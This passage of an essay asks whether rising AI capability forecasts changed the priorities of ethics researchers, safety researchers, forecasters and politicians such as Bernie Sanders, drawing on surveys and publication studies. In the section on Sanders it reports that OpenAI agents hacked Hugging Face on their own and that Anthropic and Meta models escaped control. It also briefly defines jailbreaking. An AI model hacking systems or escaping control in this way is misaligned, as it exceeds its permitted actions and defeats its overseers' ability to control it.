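Forecasters were already guessing too low before GPT-4. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how AI would score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. They greatly underestimated its progress, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). More surprises followed:

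- 2023: Forecasters in Steinhardt's second contest knew about the first error and still guessed too low for the year of GPT-4. Machine-learning experts guessed even lower.
- July 2025: AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*
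- April 2026: Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release, citing its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.
- May 2026: METR found that Mythos could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% success. In a survey held at the time, the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

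Forecasts about mathematical research are harder to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. If the chance is the same every year, it is only about 6% a year. The critic Melanie Mitchell acknowledged that by June 2026 AI had helped people solve long-standing mathematical problems. Such results are hard to compare with a forecast about seven particular problems.

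The errors in the 2022 tournament were large. Its 169 participants also predicted scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Across these three tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

These errors matter for the charge that AI's critics underestimate it because they dislike it. Superforecasters have no obvious quarrel with AI companies and earned their reputations by being accurate, yet they underestimated AI badly. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. So a critic who thought in 2022 that AI would improve slowly made the same mistake as many disinterested people. To suspect a motive, we would need evidence that the critic's predictions were worse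 than theirs or that the critic was slower to correct the mistake.

### Forecasters after the surprises

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

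Comparing only the group averages can be misleading. Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, and AI experts had also given a higher median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 (3% against 0.38%). This gives a safety researcher only weak grounds for concluding that the experts are also right about the danger. The experts had no such advantage on the questions about energy and weapons, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. A correct forecast about a mathematics test is also weak evidence that the forecaster is right about whether people can control a superintelligence.

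Since 2025 the same institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. In the summer of 2025 it asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is a level 8 "technology of the century" and agriculture a level 9 "technology of the millennium". When it repeated the question in April and May 2026, the experts' average answer had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of people in these two groups had raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% had lowered it by more than one.

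Most therefore changed their minds only modestly, although a whole level is such a large step that someone could revise their view considerably without moving that far. The median expert still did not expect AI to outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work until 2050, assuming it happens this century.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its next survey, which partly answers whether a higher forecast made the panel more afraid. The panel estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The experts said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

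These experts' risk estimates depend on capability, but a change of forecast changes them by less than the gap between 2% and 10%, because the experts already allow for both possibilities. Suppose these are the only two scenarios. An expert who sees a 20% chance of rapid progress should put the overall risk at 3.6% (a fifth of 10% plus four fifths of 2%). If surprises double that chance to 40%, the estimate rises to 5.2%. In the earlier break-even example, this increase would not change the priorities of anyone with either set of weights.

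The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask panel members which harms deserve money or laws first, so their priorities may have changed without the surveys showing it. The 2023 adversarial collaboration followed the same people for eight weeks just after GPT-4 came out, and the sceptics' median estimate of the risk hardly changed.

### Earlier dates and steady support for safety research

Katja Grace has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the answers from 2016, the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys. The first row of the table gives the year by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

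| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date moved by one year and support for safety research rose by 19 points. Between 2022 and 2023, the date came 13 years closer, but support rose by only two points, which could easily be chance. If the date had been driving support, most of the rise should have come in the second period, after ChatGPT's release.

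Many researchers evidently came to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it was more dangerous. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

The earlier rise in support may have come from researchers becoming less hopeful. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. They also gave more importance to the problem that advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. A person can reach both views without changing their mind about when advanced AI will arrive.

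Grace and colleagues asked whether safety research should get more priority than it was getting at the time, and by October 2023 governments and companies were giving it far more attention than a year before. A researcher who gave the same answer in both years may have wanted considerably more safety work in 2023 than in 2022. The surveys also reached different people each time, so they show how the field's average changed but not whether the researchers who shortened their forecasts were the ones who changed their priorities.

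The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When researchers had to name a year for a given probability, they put human-level performance at every task 17 years away. When they had to give a probability for a given year, their answers implied 34 years. They also didn't expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2116, 69 years after machines could do every task, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The change from 2022 to 2023 is still real, because the wording stayed the same, but it's hard to believe that many people choose what to work on based on a number this sensitive to wording.

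These researchers' worries didn't divide into two camps. When asked about eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Biased systems that worsen injustice ranked sixth by the number of researchers who felt extreme concern, and a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon".

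A different group of experts gave similarly mixed answers more recently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks were on the most lists (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). After three years of rapid progress, no harm, present or future, was chosen by close to half of the experts.

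### What the two fields publish

People can call a problem urgent in a survey without working on it, so their papers are a useful second measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, up to July 2025. All the ethics papers came from the FAccT and AIES conferences, which began in 2018.

They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then measured how similar the two fields' papers were in each year. The similarity increased over time, mostly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper. Ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper in the same way.

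This is the opposite of what we would expect if rapid progress had been persuading ethics researchers to share the safety camp's worries. But similar wording may not reflect similar priorities. Much early safety research studied agents that learned by trial and error in simulated environments. Both fields now study chatbots, so their abstracts would share more words even if nobody's concerns had changed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suspect that AI writing tools are making scientific prose more uniform.

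They also sorted the papers by the risks they discuss, and here the fields still look quite distinct. Discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions, dominates the ethics papers. Ethics researchers are almost alone in writing about software that manages workers, people's inability to appeal automated decisions, and AI's unequal environmental effects. Safety researchers are almost alone in writing about AI systems that improve themselves, collude with each other or give misleading accounts of their own reasoning.

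The clearest change at the ethics conferences is a growing interest in deliberate misuse. From 2024 onwards, more of their papers dealt with deepfake impersonation, cyberattacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). More capable models make all of these easier, so this shift looks like a response to capability. But it didn't lead the researchers to study uncontrollable AI, and misuse remained a small part of their work.

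The priorities of ethics organisations outside the conferences have shown similar continuity. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, called for a ban on emotion-recognition software in important decisions. The titles of its later reports, *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) and *Artificial Power* (2025), emphasise the dominance of a few companies. Some of DAIR's first research used satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid in South African neighbourhoods, and in 2024 DAIR helped data workers document their own working conditions. AI Now's emphasis did shift, but a few companies buying most of the computing power could have prompted this, regardless of AI Now's beliefs about AI capability.

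A blogger at The Algorithmic Bridge thought the ethics camp had gone quiet after GPT-4, and blamed its habit of mixing sound complaints about data and accountability with the claim that ChatGPT wasn't much good. Once that claim failed, the blogger argued, people could dismiss the complaints too. This is a plausible account of arguments on Twitter, but the blogger offered mainly personal impressions and asked readers whether they had noticed the same thing. Ethics researchers kept publishing, and in Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, safety only narrowly overtook ethics in 2025.

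The same count shows the largest change in anyone's priorities, because safety papers were rare at those conferences in 2020. A field can grow this fast without anyone in the other field changing their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers work on ethics and 30 on safety, and then 100 students join, of whom 80 choose safety. The safety share rises from 30% to 55%. The students may have chosen safety because of GPT-4, or because the jobs and grants were there.

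### Bernie Sanders and the American left

Politicians also set priorities, and they give their reasons in public. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, at first talked about AI mainly as a threat to workers. In remarks that The Independent reported in late 2025, he asked whether Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel were losing sleep over working people, and how anyone would earn a living if there were no jobs.

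Sen. Bernie Sanders was already aware of the safety camp's argument. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an op-ed on his website, he mentioned a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton and asked whether people might lose control of the planet, alongside other worries such as robot soldiers. His Senate speech of early 2026, which GovInfo reproduces, followed a similar order. He began with jobs, democracy, emotional wellbeing, education and war, then added that some "very knowledgeable people" feared a superintelligence that could escape human control.

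At this stage Sen. Bernie Sanders wanted to halt the construction of data centres. He said at Stanford in February 2026 that this would "slow down the revolution and protect workers", according to *'Slow this thing down'*, an article on his website. He made the same case at a press conference with union leaders, according to Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. When he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium, she cited government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from his office. Her list also included the "existential harm" of AI, which in that context may not have meant extinction.

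On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders went much further and announced legislation to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. His main reason was now the risk of losing control of AI. In a statement from his office, he said the companies' own leaders admitted that they were losing control of the technology.

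Sen. Bernie Sanders had new evidence for this. AI agents belonging to OpenAI had hacked the software platform Hugging Face on their own, and Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had escaped control in a similar way. The *AI Pause Letter*, which Sanders's office sent to the companies, cites these incidents and a call by scientists at the companies for a way to pause development.

The dates suggest that his concerns about jobs and corporate power came first, and that he wanted to slow AI down before he made loss of control his main argument. His policy changed along with his argument, which counts against the possible criticism that he had just found a new reason for a policy he already liked. A moratorium on data centres could protect jobs and keep electricity bills down, but a ban on superintelligence would not lower this year's electricity bill. The ban makes sense mainly for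 someone who thinks that companies might build such a system and lose control of it.

Sanders also kept his older concerns. The statement announcing the ban says that humanity's future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", which is how he talks about billionaires in his speeches. His fear of mass unemployment had always depended on AI being very capable. Believing in powerful AI seems to have widened his existing political programme, much as Bengio's list of concerns widened.

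Among others on the left, Representative Greg Casar backed the ban and complained that advanced AI was less regulated than a food truck, but Representative Ro Khanna, who had appeared with Sanders at Stanford, opposed a moratorium and wanted to "steer" AI. The left-wing news site Common Dreams reported Sanders's plans for a briefing with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, and explained Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. Socialist writers disagreed about whether the danger was real or hype, as in the earlier contrast between The Nation and International Viewpoint.

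Left-wing politicians seem to have taken advanced AI seriously sooner than left-wing intellectuals. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress on AI regulation, told Transformer that politicians meet the public every day, and that the people who approached him were worried about what AI could do. If he is right, some politicians may have followed their voters' worries without forecasting AI progress themselves.

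Ross Douthat argued in The New York Times that the left would have to choose between protecting human jobs and taxing the wealth that AI creates. He didn't expect a full left-wing programme until AI had reshaped the economy more drastically. If he is right, visible effects set political priorities more than predictions do, so a politician can accept a very high forecast of AI capability and still do little about it for years.

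### The safety camp after GPT-5

If good results should worry sceptics, disappointing ones should reassure the safety camp. The best test was the disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025, after which the safety camp's public demands didn't soften. That autumn the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, a stronger demand than the six-month pause it had called for in 2023.

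But the apparent slowdown ended within about three months, and few people would abandon a career over one disappointing product. A safety researcher could also point out that GPT-5 was better than earlier models, even if it was worse than advertised.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is the nearest thing to a measurement. It collected answers from 59 people in February 2026, six months after GPT-5's release and before a private meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The worried group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration began at 25% and ended at 20%. The definitions and participants differ, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of a collapse in concern.

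These leaders gave AI an even chance of being able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2033. Leaders who gave later dates tended to see less risk, but the correlation was weak (-0.25). Their dates were more clearly related to what they wanted to fund. Those who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

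We would expect this result if forecasts set priorities within the safety camp, but we would see it too if some respondents were generally more relaxed about AI and gave relaxed answers to everything. The question was also ambiguous. One commenter pointed out that some respondents probably imagined a larger budget for everything, while others imagined a fixed one and had to cut something.

Surprisingly, the most popular choice was preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more effort to go into this. Concentrated power has long been one of the ethics camp's main concerns, although ethics researchers usually mean the power companies have now, not a future coup. Only 15% of respondents put technical safety research among the three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources.

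Some of this may reflect who was invited. Commenters objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos before the meeting had argued for giving human takeovers more attention. Another reader noted that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become safety leaders, and that AI ethicists wouldn't attend such a meeting. Anyone who lost their sense of urgency after GPT-5 and left the field would also be missing.

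The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts regularly, so outsiders can check whether it responds to bad news as well as good. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Its forecasts cover a huge range, though. A commenter on the survey of safety leaders noted that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195.

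With a range that wide, a disappointing year barely matters. Someone who works on AI safety because of a 25% chance that dangerous systems will arrive by 2030 has nearly as much reason to do so at 20%. That is reasonable, but it means that slowdowns have little effect on the safety camp's priorities, just as breakthroughs have little effect on those of a sceptic who starts with a very low estimate of the risk. We criticised Narayanan and Kapoor's theory for being compatible with both weak models and strong ones, and the same criticism applies here. A safety researcher who thinks slow progress could change their priorities should be able to say how many years of it would be enough.

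### Forecasts and priorities side by side

The groups can be sorted by what changed. One result needs its own category, because support for safety research grew most while researchers' forecasts did not change.

| What changed | Who, and when |
|---|---|
| Forecast and priority | Sanders, from late 2025 to September 2026, if his growing emphasis on loss of control reflects a new forecast |
| Forecast only | AI researchers, 2022 to 2023; Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 to 2026 |
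| Priority only | AI researchers, 2016 to 2022 |
| Neither, as far as their published work shows | DAIR since 2021; the Future of Life Institute after GPT-5 |

The last row is the least certain. DAIR publishes research rather than forecasts, so its staff could privately expect far more of AI than they did in 2021. If so, they belong in the second row, and their priorities would look independent of capability rather than protected from it.

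Funding could have changed priorities in all of these groups. AI companies hire safety researchers, and philanthropists who fear extinction pay for fellowships, so the safety field could have grown after 2020 even if students had never read a forecast. Separating the effect of funding from the effect of forecasts would require comparing universities that received new safety funding with similar ones that didn't.

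Elections matter more for politicians. Congress faced midterm elections in November 2026, when many voters were angry about data centres and electricity bills, and a candidate could oppose AI companies for that reason alone. Sanders wasn't on the ballot, so the midterms explain his allies' behaviour better than his own.

Visible harm may be the main reason the ethics camp's priorities didn't change. Ocasio-Cortez could point to surveillance and sexual deepfakes that had already happened, and neither requires superintelligence. Better models made deepfakes easier to produce, so AI progress gave people who cared about present harms more of them to work on. An ethics researcher could have revised their forecast after every surprise since GPT-4 and still found more reasons to continue the same work.
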